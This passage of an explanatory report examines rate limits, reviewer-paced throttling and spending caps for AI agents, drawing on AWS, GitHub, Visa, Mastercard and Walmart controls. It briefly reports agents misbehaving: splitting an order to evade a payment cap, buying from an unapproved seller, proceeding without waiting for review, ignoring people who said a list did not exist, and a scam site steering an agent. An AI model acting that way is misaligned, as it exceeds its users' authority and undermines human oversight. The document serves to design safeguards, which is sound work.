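Cloudflare's limiter handled several billion requests a day, so saving memory mattered. A shop that allows 20 refunds an hour needs to store only 20 timestamps, so it has no reason to use an estimate.

### Minimum gaps and concurrency caps

The limiter can also require a gap between actions, such as three minutes after each refund. With a strict gap, one late refund delays all the later ones. The *generic cell rate algorithm*, developed for telecommunications networks, allows for such delays by letting an action arrive slightly early. Suppose the gap is three minutes and the allowance is one minute. If the second refund leaves at minute 4 instead of minute 3, the third can still leave at minute 6.

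All of these methods can enforce "20 refunds an hour", but they permit very different bursts:

| Method | What the limiter stores | Most refunds in two minutes | Most refunds in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count | 40 | 40 |
| Sliding log | The times of the last 20 refunds | 20 | 20 |
| Sliding counter | Two counts | about 20 | about 40 |
| Token bucket of 5 | Tokens left and when it last added any | 5 | 25 |
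| Three-minute gap | The time of the last refund | 1 | 21 |

The sliding counter does worse over an hour because it assumes that the previous hour's refunds were evenly spread. If all 20 went out at 13:59, the estimate starts falling at 14:00, and the limiter allows another refund every three minutes while the first 20 are still less than an hour old.

The choice of method matters more when someone notices a fault quickly. If a fault goes unnoticed for a 15-hour night, the shop can lose about $30,000 at $100 a refund with any of the methods. But if an employee notices within ten minutes, the shop could already have lost $4,000 with the fixed window, $800 with the token bucket, or $400 with the three-minute gap. Good monitoring is therefore much more useful when the limiter also prevents bursts.

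A minimum gap between calls can fail when calls run in parallel, just as a cap on a total can. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example rule that forbids a transfer if another one finished less than a minute ago. Two transfers that start together would both pass, because neither has finished. Adding a concurrency cap of one prevents this.

For a concurrency cap, the limiter adds one to a counter when a task starts and subtracts one when it ends. The cap controls the rate only indirectly, because the rate also depends on how long each task takes. The design guide describes a refund agent whose billing system accepts 10 calls a minute and takes two to five seconds to handle each one. The guide caps the agent at six calls at once. Running six calls at a time without a break would produce between 72 and 180 calls a minute, so the cap wouldn't keep the agent within the billing system's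 limit. The agent also needs a rate limit, and the guide recommends one for each tool.

### Where the limiter can sit

The company that runs an agent's model can slow the whole agent down, because the agent has to call the model to plan each step. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for each customer organisation, and the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. Running more copies of an agent doesn't raise the limit, since it covers the whole organisation. But the provider counts requests to the model and the text that goes in and out, and these counts are a poor measure of what the agent then does, because one reply from the model can ask for a search or for several refunds.

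**The software that runs the agent**, called the harness, can enforce rate limits. In GitHub's agentic workflows, for example, agents carry out jobs in a software project. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the agent itself can only read. To make a change, such as opening an issue or posting a comment, it sends a request to a separate step that checks, records and limits changes. By default, a workflow can assign one task to another agent and start one further workflow. GitHub sets these limits because agents can multiply. If each agent starts three more, the fifth generation has 243 agents, whereas with a limit of one it has a single agent.

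GitHub also enforces delays of ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between workflow launches, which users can't switch off. It uses these speed caps to spread out the load. Ten seconds would hardly be enough for a person to step in, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds to judge even a short description. For sensitive actions, GitHub offers a manual approval step.

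A project can also limit how often each user starts a workflow, for example to five runs an hour. By default, GitHub exempts everyone with permission to write to the project. This default makes sense for stopping strangers from flooding a public project with requests, but the people it exempts may be the ones whose agents most need the limit.

**A gateway in front of the tools.** A gateway handles the calls of many agents, whichever model or harness they use, and the agents can't change its rules. AWS added two kinds of limit to its AgentCore gateway in August 2026. The first kind covers requests, text tokens and open connections. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that the deployer sorts traffic into groups, for example by user or by tool, and sets a rate for each. A request must satisfy every limit that applies to it, and a rate of zero blocks a caller completely.

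These limits are set per second or per minute, so the lowest whole-number limit above zero is one request a minute, or 60 an hour, which is three times what the shop wants. If the limiting service fails, the gateway lets requests through, which is why AWS tells customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. That default is sensible for a website, where a broken limiter shouldn't shut out every visitor, but the shop would want refund payments to wait until the limiter works again.

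AWS's other kind of limit, *temporal policies*, is based on a record of what the agent has already done. One of AWS's examples forbids a fourth transfer within five minutes. A rule can look back up to 24 hours, so the shop could cap refunds at 20 an hour. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the count covers only a single session, which is a group of calls to which the caller gives the same label. For the cap to cover all refunds, the shop would need its own software, outside the agents' control, to give them all the same label.

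The service that receives the action can apply the limit. For a shop's refunds, this is the payment company, which sees every refund, including any that bypass the shop's gateway. It can also measure effects directly, such as the money moved. For example, the hosting company Railway added a delay to deletions on its own service after the PocketOS incident. But the payment company may know only the shop's account, and so be unable to tell an agent's refund from one an employee typed in. It may also choose limits to protect its own systems, without knowing how many refunds the shop's staff can check.

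The shop would benefit from using more than one of these. A gateway limit could match the reviewers' pace, and a looser limit at the payment company would still apply if someone misconfigured the gateway.

### When the count says little about the harm

A limiter counts actions, but the shop cares about damage, and the two can come apart in several ways.

A limit on the number of requests does not limit how much each request does. AWS's gateway counts a request as one unit whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds, and an email to a thousand customers is also a single request. An agent limited to ten requests an hour could therefore send 10,000 emails in that hour.

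Agents that each stay within their own limit can still take many actions together. If fifty agents each have a bucket of 10 tokens and gain one token a minute, they can take 500 actions at once and 3,500 in the first hour. A shared limit caps the total, but on its own it lets one busy agent use up everyone's allowance. An example from AWS combines the two, with 100 requests a minute for a group of users and 20 for each member.

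Retries at several layers multiply the load. If a payment call fails, the tool may try it three times, the harness may call the tool three times, and the model may request the refund three times, which turns one refund into 27 attempts. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that calls a broken tool all night. A rate limit keeps down the cost of such a loop, but the failed attempts can still use up the allowance and block valid refunds. If each refund carries a fixed identifier, the limiter can recognise repeated attempts and count them as one. Reviewers would also see one request in their queue instead of 27.

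Harm can build up from steps that each look fine. AWS gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the amount that needs approval, until the total exceeds the budget. A limit on the number of orders might stop this eventually, but only a running total measures how much the agent has spent.

Some harmful acts, like the PocketOS deletion, need only one call. Sechrist's *Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents* argues that rate limits control volume, but many of an agent's risks don't come from volume. It proposes "harm limiting", in which services would label the data they return, for example as safe to reuse, for internal use only or in need of review. Sechrist concedes that no common format for such labels exists. The labels would also work only if the model followed them, whereas a limiter works whatever the model does.

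### Weighted limits

A deployer can bring the count closer to the harm by charging more for some actions than for others. Network engineers already do this when they charge one token per byte, so that a large packet costs more than a small one. The shop could charge its refund agents like this:

| Action | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0 |
| Email customers | 1 per recipient |
| Refund up to $50 | 2 |
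| Refund more than $50 | 10 |

With a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains 20 an hour, the agents can send ten small refunds at once, or two large ones. An email to a thousand customers takes 1,000 tokens, so the agents can never send it on their own, and the limiter would have to pass it to a person. Any action that takes more tokens than the bucket can hold needs approval, so a weighted limit gives some control over a single harmful call.

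If each weight reflects the worst an action could do, the limit on tokens also limits the total harm. AWS's documentation describes a simple version for money. The rule adds up an agent's transfers over five minutes and refuses any that would bring the total to 3,000, so the agent can make two transfers of 1,000 in that time but not a third.

The hard part is choosing the weights. AWS's gateway faces a mild form of the problem with text tokens, because the length of a model's answer isn't known in advance. It deducts an estimate, then corrects it when the provider reports the actual use. The deduction for a refund can't be corrected this way, because nobody reports the refund's actual harm. The limiter can read the amount and the number of recipients from the request, which is much safer than relying on the agent's own description, but a $40 refund to a fraudster looks the same as one to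 an honest customer and gets the same weight.

Running totals also need a record of past actions that the deployer can trust. According to InfoQ, keeping one for Dogwood, the open-source language in which customers write AWS's temporal policies, takes reliable timestamps, durable storage, and a rule for when to delete the sensitive data that builds up. Checks can take longer as the record grows. The tools that can analyse AWS's simpler policies mathematically don't work on rules that depend on history, so a deployer has more reason to test those rules on real traffic. AWS lets customers run a rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them.

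### Limits that tighten as risk rises

The weights are fixed, but a deployer can let the limit itself change, so that the agents slow down when something looks wrong or when fewer people are watching. Polli and colleagues' draft allows a server to lower a caller's allowance from one request to the next, for instance during an attack. AWS advertises permissions that narrow automatically when no person is engaged with the agent.

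For the shop, the presence of staff is probably the best signal to start with. For example, the agents could be allowed to send 20 refunds an hour while an employee is working through the queue, and two an hour otherwise. A fault that lasts all night could then cost about $3,000 instead of $30,000. The rule doesn't require judging which refunds look suspicious, but it assumes that an employee clicking through the queue is paying attention.

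Other signals reveal more about the agent's conduct, such as the share of refunds that go to new accounts or how often the limiter has had to refuse the agent's requests. Unlike a circuit breaker, the limit can adjust gradually, so a false alarm does less harm. But legitimate refunds rise after Christmas, and a limiter that tightens in response will slow payments when the most customers are waiting. A slow fault that keeps every signal near normal won't trigger the limiter at all. Turan's guard had trouble distinguishing dangerous coding actions from safe ones, and there is little reason to expect refunds to be much easier to judge.

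Tightening a limit by hand during an incident can be slow, and it can reset the count. On AWS's gateway, a change to an ordinary rate limit takes up to 30 seconds to apply, and an agent can do a lot in that time. A change to a temporal policy ends all open sessions, and new ones begin with an empty history. If the agents have already sent 15 refunds this hour and the shop lowers the limit from 20 to five, the count restarts at zero and they can send five more. It is better to write the stricter limit into the rules beforehand, with the conditions that trigger it.

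## Pacing coding and office agents to their reviewers

Reid and colleagues would tie the agents' speed limit to measurements of the reviewers' work. Letting agents work faster whenever staff are present is a cruder rule.

### Reviewer capacity thresholds

The deployer sets each reviewer's sustainable load separately for each level of risk. For example, a software team might decide that one person can properly review eight changes to the payment code in a day, or 30 changes to the documentation. The system then tracks six quantities. Reid and colleagues list them but give no warning signs, so the ones in this table are suggestions.

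| Quantity | Possible sign of overload |
|---|---|
| Age of requests in the queue | Requests wait longer before anyone opens them |
| Approvals per hour | The number rises although the work is no easier |
| Time spent on each request | It falls |
| Share of requests that reviewers escalate | It falls, because asking a colleague takes time |
| Share of proposals that reviewers overrule | It drifts towards zero |
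| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | It falls |

Queue length is the easiest of these measures to watch, but it can stay the same while reviews get shorter. Suppose a reviewer receives 12 changes an hour and spends five minutes on each. If the agents start sending 24 an hour and the reviewer cuts the time to two and a half minutes, the queue doesn't grow, and a rule based only on its length leaves the agents at full speed. Someone tracking approvals per hour and time per request would notice the shorter reviews the same morning.

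A team can plant errors to check whether the faster reviews are worse. If it plants ten a week and its reviewers normally catch 80%, they will catch six or fewer in about one week in eight by chance, so the team would need roughly a month of results to tell a real decline from bad luck.

Reid and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how much workload impairs review. People first judge a set of past cases with all the time they need. The deployer then mixes those cases into the normal stream and compares what reviewers catch under everyday pressure with the earlier judgments.

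When the reviewers' load exceeds the threshold, the system can add delay between agents' tasks. Holding finished changes instead wouldn't reduce the number to review. Adding delay works immediately, but it also slows urgent work. Pausing only low-priority agents spares the urgent work, as long as someone has ranked the agents beforehand. Adding reviewers takes the longest to help, because people who don't know the code need more time for each change.

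Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues would let them stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, roll back actions that are waiting to take effect, or switch the work to manual.

### Slow reviewers already hold agents back

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study used employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for various jobs, a staff survey, Slack communication patterns, calendars, interviewers' scorecards for job candidates, and interviews with 17 employees.

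By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, they were working 19. These figures include the hours of sub-agents working in parallel, leave out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assume that every employee works 40 hours a week. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the overall ratio would be four to one.

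Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that these agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. A model that worked twice as fast would shorten the session to 90 minutes, while a person who answered twice as fast would shorten it to 60. A company that wants more output therefore gains much more by hurrying its reviewers than by buying a faster model.

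*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, in which case letting it wait is an inexpensive way to get a person's attention on the work.

The study estimates that, at 250 words a minute, reading everything the agents write would take up much of an employee's week, and for engineers it would be impossible. Hochstein gives the hours by department, and the last column shows how much an employee could read in ten hours a week.

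| Department | Hours to read a week of one person's agent output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

A pacing rule that required people to read everything agents produce might be tolerable in marketing, but in engineering it would cut the agents' output by about 98%. Much of that output is probably intermediate text that nobody needs, so a rule for engineers should count something narrower, such as finished code changes.

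Waiting for a person acts as an unplanned limit on agents, but an unreliable one, because it holds back only one agent at a time. An employee whose agent is waiting can start another, and both then need the same person's attention. Agents are also bad at signalling which request matters. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children, one asking for a juice box to be opened as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. The programmer Simon Willison says in a recorded talk, *cognitive cost*, that running four agents in parallel wears him out by 11 in the morning.

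The limit also weakens as agents stop less often. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

Anthropic's staff responded by building tools to manage the volume of agent work. They wrote agents that sort other agents' requests, had one agent review another's output, and gave agents performance reviews. The study calls this *meta-work*, and its share of employees' Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. These figures are rough because an automatic classifier produced them from 2,000 one-line chat summaries. One employee described constant pressure to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, which may explain why none of these measures slows the agents.

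Anthropic sells the agents it studied and has not released the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of the company's expected stock listing. The reading times are the safest part to rely on, since anyone can redo the arithmetic for their own agents.

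### The case for slower coding agents

Some software developers want to slow agents down. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, argues that a human programmer is a useful bottleneck. One person can only make so many mistakes in a day, and when they start to cause trouble, somebody stops to clean up. A group of agents produces small flaws much faster, and no one notices the damage until a new feature won't fit or a release deletes users' data.

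Suppose agents leave one flaw in every thousand lines of code, and a developer can find and fix five flaws a day. The developer can keep up with 5,000 lines a day, but 20,000 lines a day would leave 15 new flaws in the code every day, or 300 after 20 working days.

Zechner thinks the agents can't simply repair this later. Before changing code, an agent has to search for the relevant parts, and the larger the codebase, the more it misses. It then writes a second version of something that already exists, which makes the codebase even larger. If he is right, agents become less able to fix flaws as the flaws pile up, and a team that waits too long may not recover.

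He therefore advises developers to limit how much code they let agents generate each day, in line with how much they can review. He recommends that people write the architecture and main interfaces by hand, because the effort of building something teaches them how it works. He would still let agents do tasks that don't require understanding the whole system, that they can check themselves, or that nobody's income depends on, provided a person makes the final judgement. Zechner calls his evidence of declining software quality anecdotal. Willison (2026) agrees that code now changes faster than people can reason about it, but isn't convinced that writing by hand is the best remedy.

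Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, is concerned with *cognitive debt*, the gap between what a system does and what its team knows it does. He objects to treating the agent's speed as given. His car can do 150 miles an hour, and he doesn't drive it at that speed through a town. Teams can likewise choose how fast an agent generates code, and he would have them choose separately for each part of a program:

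- The core business logic gets a low limit, as does any code that is hard to test or closely tied to other code.
- Boilerplate and the code that connects a program to outside services can go fast, because the patterns are familiar and tests catch mistakes quickly.
- Work with no precedent goes slowly, since the team has to try things out and learn from the results.

Richardson also describes a non-numerical limit, which requires a team member to understand a change before it goes in. The agents then work only as fast as people learn. But people misjudge their own understanding, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did when they were confident about code with hidden defects.

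He adds that slowing down may not reduce output. If agents send more changes than the team's testing and release system can process, fewer may reach users than at a slower pace.

### The case for better checks

On the day Zechner's essay appeared, Bob (2026), in *Agents Don't Need to Slow Down. They Need to Learn*, replied that speed limits are the wrong solution. Bob is an AI agent that, according to the post, often runs more than 100 sessions a day. In the setup the post describes, each change has to pass more than ten automatic checks. The system stores over 130 lessons from past mistakes and adds the relevant ones to later sessions, and a language model grades every session. The post compares this to a company with 50 engineers, which would give them automated tests and code review rather than tell them to slow down.

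In the example above, better checks work as well as a speed limit, because the developer can keep up with 20,000 lines a day if the checks cut the flaws to one in every 4,000 lines. So the dispute is largely about whether automatic checks can catch the flaws that matter. The checks named in Bob's post cover things like types, formatting, leaked passwords and broken links, while Zechner worries about duplicated code and needless complexity. As Zechner had already pointed out, a stored lesson helps only after somebody has noticed the mistake. Bob's post gives no defect rate.

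The comparison with 50 engineers also overlooks that a new engineer can review code, while a new agent only adds code to review. Bob's setup includes a lesson for sessions stuck waiting for review, which prompts the agent to make progress anyway. Waiting for review therefore doesn't slow Bob down as it still does Anthropic's waiting agents.

*The red flag for AI?* (Palmer, 2026) compares human review of every AI decision to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, the "Red Flag Act", which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle, holding it to walking pace. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, expects people who insist on a human checkpoint in every decision to lose the benefits of AI to others with more sensible controls. He prefers testing before deployment, live monitoring, circuit breakers and review by a different AI model. He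 would keep prior human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

The comparison works well against a rule that has a person approve everything, whatever the risk, but less well against pacing. The man with the flag walked at the same speed on an empty road as on a busy one, while a pacing rule lets agents go faster when there are more reviewers or the work is less risky. Palmer says cars have brakes so that they can safely go faster than walking pace, but a safe speed still depends on how far ahead the driver can see and how quickly the car stops. Similarly, a circuit breaker leaves the deployer with whatever the agents did before it tripped, and a rate limit keeps that amount small.

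Review by a different model is inexpensive and probably worth having, but models can share mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four agents, built on models from more than one company, spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents were collaborating, with no assigned reviewer, so the case is weak evidence about formal review, but it is a reason not to assume that a second model will disagree with the first.

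### Which work to pace and which to triage

Triage means sorting actions by risk so that people review only some of them. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people would review those that are high-impact, irreversible, unusual, low-confidence or visible outside the organisation. Many engineers already sort their work informally. When Anthropic interviewed its engineers in 2025, it found that they tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring.

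People who receive work from agents they don't control can't slow those agents down, so triage is also their main option. Willison reports that the SQLite project refuses code written by agents but accepts bug reports from them if the reports include a test that reproduces the bug. The test saves SQLite's developers time. When AI-generated reports flooded the project's forum, it moved them to a separate one.

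The weakness of triage is that it judges actions one at a time. A developer can undo almost any single change to a program, so triage by reversibility would let nearly all changes through. After three months, other code depends on those changes, and undoing them may mean rebuilding much of the program. Wrong refunds don't build on each other like this, since a mistaken $15 refund in March doesn't make a refund in June harder to judge.

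This suggests pacing work in which errors accumulate, and triaging work in which they stay separate:

| Work | Do errors build on each other? | Can automatic checks catch them? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and boilerplate code | Rarely | Usually | Triage, with little human review |
| Core business logic and architecture | Yes | Partly | Pacing |
| Small refunds and routine invoices | Rarely | Partly | Triage, with audits |
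| Contracts and emails to customers | Sometimes | Rarely | Approval of each one, at the approvers' pace |
| Deleting a production database | One error is enough | Partly | Approval and a delay |

Most organisations would need both triage and a pacing rule. Triage lowers the number of actions that need review, but that number still rises with total volume. At Anthropic, code changes (commits) per engineer in 2026 reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. With that growth, a team that had people review 20% of its changes in December would have to cut the share to about 4% to keep the same review workload. At some point, the team will be skipping human review of changes that it would have called risky a year earlier. A pacing rule forces it to choose between that and slowing down.

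Triage also depends on sorting actions correctly, and the guard that Turan tested couldn't cleanly separate dangerous coding actions from safe ones. An agent's own confidence is a poor guide as well, since Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate it. A team could therefore have people review a random sample of the actions that triage lets through. If reviewers keep finding problems, the team can review a larger share and slow the agents so that reviewers can keep up.

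### Evidence on defects

None of these works measures whether pacing reduces defects or incidents. Reid and colleagues recommend their thresholds as a control but give no results from a deployment. Zechner and Richardson argue from experience and analogy, and Bob's post reports the agent's productivity without comparing it to a slower agent. The closest evidence comes from the patent examiners, but they were reviewing applications written by humans and had hours for each.

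Wilmers and colleagues compared the quality of code written by agents with that of code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same folder. The company's engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds at similar rates, which seems to count against Zechner. But if fast agents make a whole codebase harder to work in, the hand-written code in the same folder suffers too, and the comparison would not show it. Deletions also reflect only the problems that people found, and the main measure stops after 90 days.

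A company with many teams could test pacing by capping the number of agent changes per reviewer in a random half of them for six months, then comparing planted errors caught, bug fixes and finished features between the two groups. Random selection matters because teams left to themselves will probably adopt a cap after a bad month, and many would have improved without one. The difference in finished features would be an estimate of how many the cap prevented, which is the loss Palmer fears.

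## Velocity caps on agents that spend money

Payments are easier to limit than code changes because every payment has an amount, a recipient and a time, and goes through companies that can refuse it. A limiter can't measure how much trouble a code change will cause. Card companies capped people's spending long before agents existed.

Suppose the online shop adds a second agent, which buys packaging and office supplies, and gives it a way to pay.

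### How a card network checks an agent's payment

A card payment involves the cardholder, the merchant, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the *issuer*, the bank that gave out the card. For payments by agents, Visa has designed extra checks in a system called Intelligent Commerce:

1. The cardholder registers a card with one agent. Visa issues a substitute card number, called a *payment token*, that only this agent can use, so the agent doesn't have to keep the real number.
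2. The cardholder sets up a passkey, a login tied to a phone or computer. According to Visa's integration documents, an agent whose user has no passkey can't create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved an exception.
3. The cardholder gives an instruction and confirms it with the passkey. An example in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) asks for black running shoes in size 10.5, with a purchase limit of $150.
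4. The agent finds a pair for $140 and asks for credentials to pay that amount to that merchant. Visa compares the request with the instruction.
5. The merchant asks for the money. Visa compares the merchant's request with the agent's.
6. The issuer approves or declines the payment, as it does for any other card payment.

The check in step 4 stops an agent that asks for too much, and the one in step 5 stops a merchant that charges more than the agent agreed to. A Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* said the company loads the cardholder's instruction into its network. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the model's memory. If a scam website gets the agent to try to buy a $900 gift card, Visa should refuse to provide the credentials, because the request doesn't match the instruction.

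Issuers and businesses can also set rules for a whole card. Among Visa's rules for business cards are one that blocks online payments above a chosen amount and one that blocks payments in chosen countries. Eco's *AI Agent Spend Controls* (2026), an explainer from a stablecoin company, sorts such controls by how much an agent can spend, whom it can pay, when it can pay and whether a person has to confirm. For the purchasing agent, the shop might combine several:

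| Cap on | Example | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No payment above $200 | One large mistake |
| Merchant | Three named suppliers | Payments to strangers |
| Total in a period | $500 an hour | A long run of mistakes |
| Number in a period | Five payments a day | A stream of tiny payments |
| Lifetime | The card expires on Friday | Spending after the job is over |

### What payment companies and shops offered in 2026

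Visa describes its system as still in development and deployment. In April 2026 it added Intelligent Commerce Connect, which gives businesses spending controls and authentication through a single connection, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Aims to Give Businesses Agentic Commerce On-Ramp*. Most purchases still involve a person. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a market in which the agent recommends or partly carries out a purchase and the user gives the final approval. Visa argues that payments with nobody present need new ways to prove what the user wanted and new rules on liability.

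Mastercard's Agent Pay works much like Visa's system, according to another explainer from Eco. The cardholder sets a spending ceiling, permitted merchant types and an expiry date. Mastercard creates a payment token tied to those terms and checks each payment against them.

Mastercard has a separate service, Agent Pay for Machines, for agents that make many small payments to other software. In Mastercard's example, an agent building a website for a coffee shop finds a photographer, a writer and a hosting company and presents a plan with a budget. The owner approves a spending limit, which a program on a blockchain records. The agent then pays with vouchers that sellers can verify at once and redeem later in batches. The limit caps the total but not the speed of spending, so the agent can spend all of it within seconds of the owner's approval. Mastercard guarantees settlement to the sellers,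 so an owner who spots a mistake after a seller has accepted the voucher presumably still owes the money.

Other protocols let agents pay in *stablecoins*, digital currencies pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. With x402, named after the web's status code for "Payment Required", a server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. According to research by Visa and the data firm Artemis, x402 handled 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million between May 2025 and 21 April 2026. The newer Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks. Visa's own totals work out to an average payment of about 14 cents on x402 and 22 cents on the newer protocol, although Visa describes the average on both as a fraction of a cent.

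A cap on each payment is almost useless when payments are that small. An agent that makes 5,000 payments of 14 cents in an hour spends $700, yet each payment is far below any cap a person would be likely to set. Eco lists two wallet controls that could help. A *session key* is a temporary key that lets the agent sign payments only within set terms. A single-use authorisation permits one transfer, but the agent might request hundreds more, so limiting its total spending still requires a running total.

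Shops can impose limits too. In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, along with a gateway and terms of use for agents. According to the Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), customers register each assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can require approval for every purchase or let the assistant buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and they can delete the profile at any time. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. An agent's purchases also appear separately from the customer's own, which may matter as much as the cap because it helps customers notice mistakes sooner.

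### The most an agent can lose before someone notices

Say the shop's only limit on the purchasing agent is $200 per payment. At six one evening, a fault makes the agent reorder packaging every 30 seconds, and nobody looks until nine the next morning. By the loss-before-stop formula, the shop can lose

2 payments a minute × $200 × 900 minutes = $360,000.

The card's credit limit would probably stop the agent first, but the bank based that limit on the shop's finances, not the agent's job. If the shop adds a cap of $500 an hour, it can lose at most $7,500 in 15 hours.

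The table compares several limits that the shop could add to the $200 cap. The hourly cap covers any 60-minute period, and the daily cap resets at midnight.

| Added limit | Most the shop can lose in 10 minutes | Most the shop can lose overnight |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $360,000 |
| $500 an hour | $500 | $7,500 |
| $500 an hour and $1,000 a day | $500 | $2,000 |
| A fixed budget of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

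The daily cap lets through $2,000 because the night spans two calendar days. Visa's rules for commercial cards all follow the time zone specified at setup, so a shop that enters the wrong one may have its daily cap reset in the middle of the afternoon.

The fixed budget gives the lowest overnight loss, and it still limits losses if nobody looks for a month. But it also runs out in normal use, so someone has to top it up. That could be an advantage if the person checks what the agent bought before adding more.

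Each of these limits also blocks some legitimate purchases. The shop may want a $600 bulk order of boxes at a good price, and the agent can't place it. If the agent splits the order into three payments of $200, it evades the per-payment cap, but the hourly cap stops the third payment. It is better for the limiter to send the $600 order to a person.

### User limits and fraud checks

Besides any cap the user sets, banks and card companies run *velocity checks*, fraud rules that react to unusually fast payments even when the user's cap allows them. Luchkovskyi's *Card Risk Rules & Decline Reasons* lists one card provider's rules, which decline a card after more than two online payments within five minutes.

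Such a rule can block an agent that is doing its job. In another example from Visa's developer guide, an agent buys a parent's list of back-to-school supplies for under $100 in total. If the agent buys from four shops within a minute, the rule declines the third payment, even though the parent approved the whole list.

The rule also does little to control spending. An agent can make two payments every five minutes, or 24 an hour, without triggering it. At $200 each, the shop's faulty purchasing agent could spend $72,000 in a night, which is less than $360,000 but still too high to be a sensible budget.

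Fraud systems learn from how people shop, and agents shop differently. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks didn't build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. According to Eco, Mastercard's scoring system now factors in which agent is paying, where its session came from and how recently the user gave consent. Those signals should help distinguish a registered agent from a thief with a stolen card number, but they help less when the registered agent itself goes wrong, because its identity and the user's consent are still valid.

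Tuning fraud checks to suit agents also creates a risk. If issuers stop treating quick bursts of payments as suspicious, a runaway agent will look normal, and the user's own cap will become the main protection against it.

### What caps miss

The running-shoe instruction has a "purchase limit" of $150, while the school-supply instruction limits the "total purchase amount". Read literally, the shoe instruction would let an agent buy five pairs at $140 each, though a person would know that one pair was enough. A cap on the total or a limit of one purchase per instruction would prevent this, but a user who thinks of the $150 as a price ceiling may not think to add either.

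**Payments spread over several agents or cards.** Walmart's system counts each assistant's spending separately. A customer who gives three assistants $200 each has allowed $600 in total, and may have forgotten the first limit by the time they set the third. If the customer also has an agent with a card and another with a stablecoin wallet, no single company sees all the spending. A card issuer can see and could jointly cap all the payment tokens that draw on one of its cards, but not those on other banks' cards. The only reliable way to cap spending across all agents is to limit the money they can reach, for example by giving them a separate account with $300 and no overdraft.

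The worked example counts every wrong payment as a loss, but the shop could return the packaging or dispute the charge. Card networks let cardholders dispute payments, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) points out that they also voluntarily protect cardholders from unauthorised transactions beyond what US law requires. The association, which represents retail banks, warns that newer payment systems may offer less protection and that agents looking for the lowest fees may choose them. Visa's summary of its research with Artemis also notes that dispute rules assume one clear order. When agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong.

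The shop should set a lower cap for stablecoin payments than for card payments, or have the wallet hold each stablecoin payment for a few hours. A hold would defeat the purpose of a 14-cent payment for data that the agent needs now, but it makes more sense for a $2,000 transfer to a new supplier.

### Who pays when an agent keeps to its limit but not its instructions

An agent can obey every cap on amounts and still buy something nobody approved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves the renewal of a contract with a named supplier. The agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. The payment is well within the card's limit, but the company didn't approve it. A limit on which merchants the agent can pay would stop this purchase, but would still let the agent order the wrong goods from the right supplier.

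In ordinary purchasing, companies already address this by having people confirm payments. In the survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of finance chiefs said they require two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. That works for a few large invoices a day, but reviewers can't keep up with an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases.

In November 2026, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed who should bear the loss when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A shopper's grounds for a dispute also depend on whether they used a credit or a debit card. An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their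 software exceeds its instructions.

The argument for charging providers is that they can improve the software and shoppers can't. But many instructions are vague. If someone asks for "a decent laptop under $500" and hates the one that arrives, it is hard to say whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the buyer gave poor ones.

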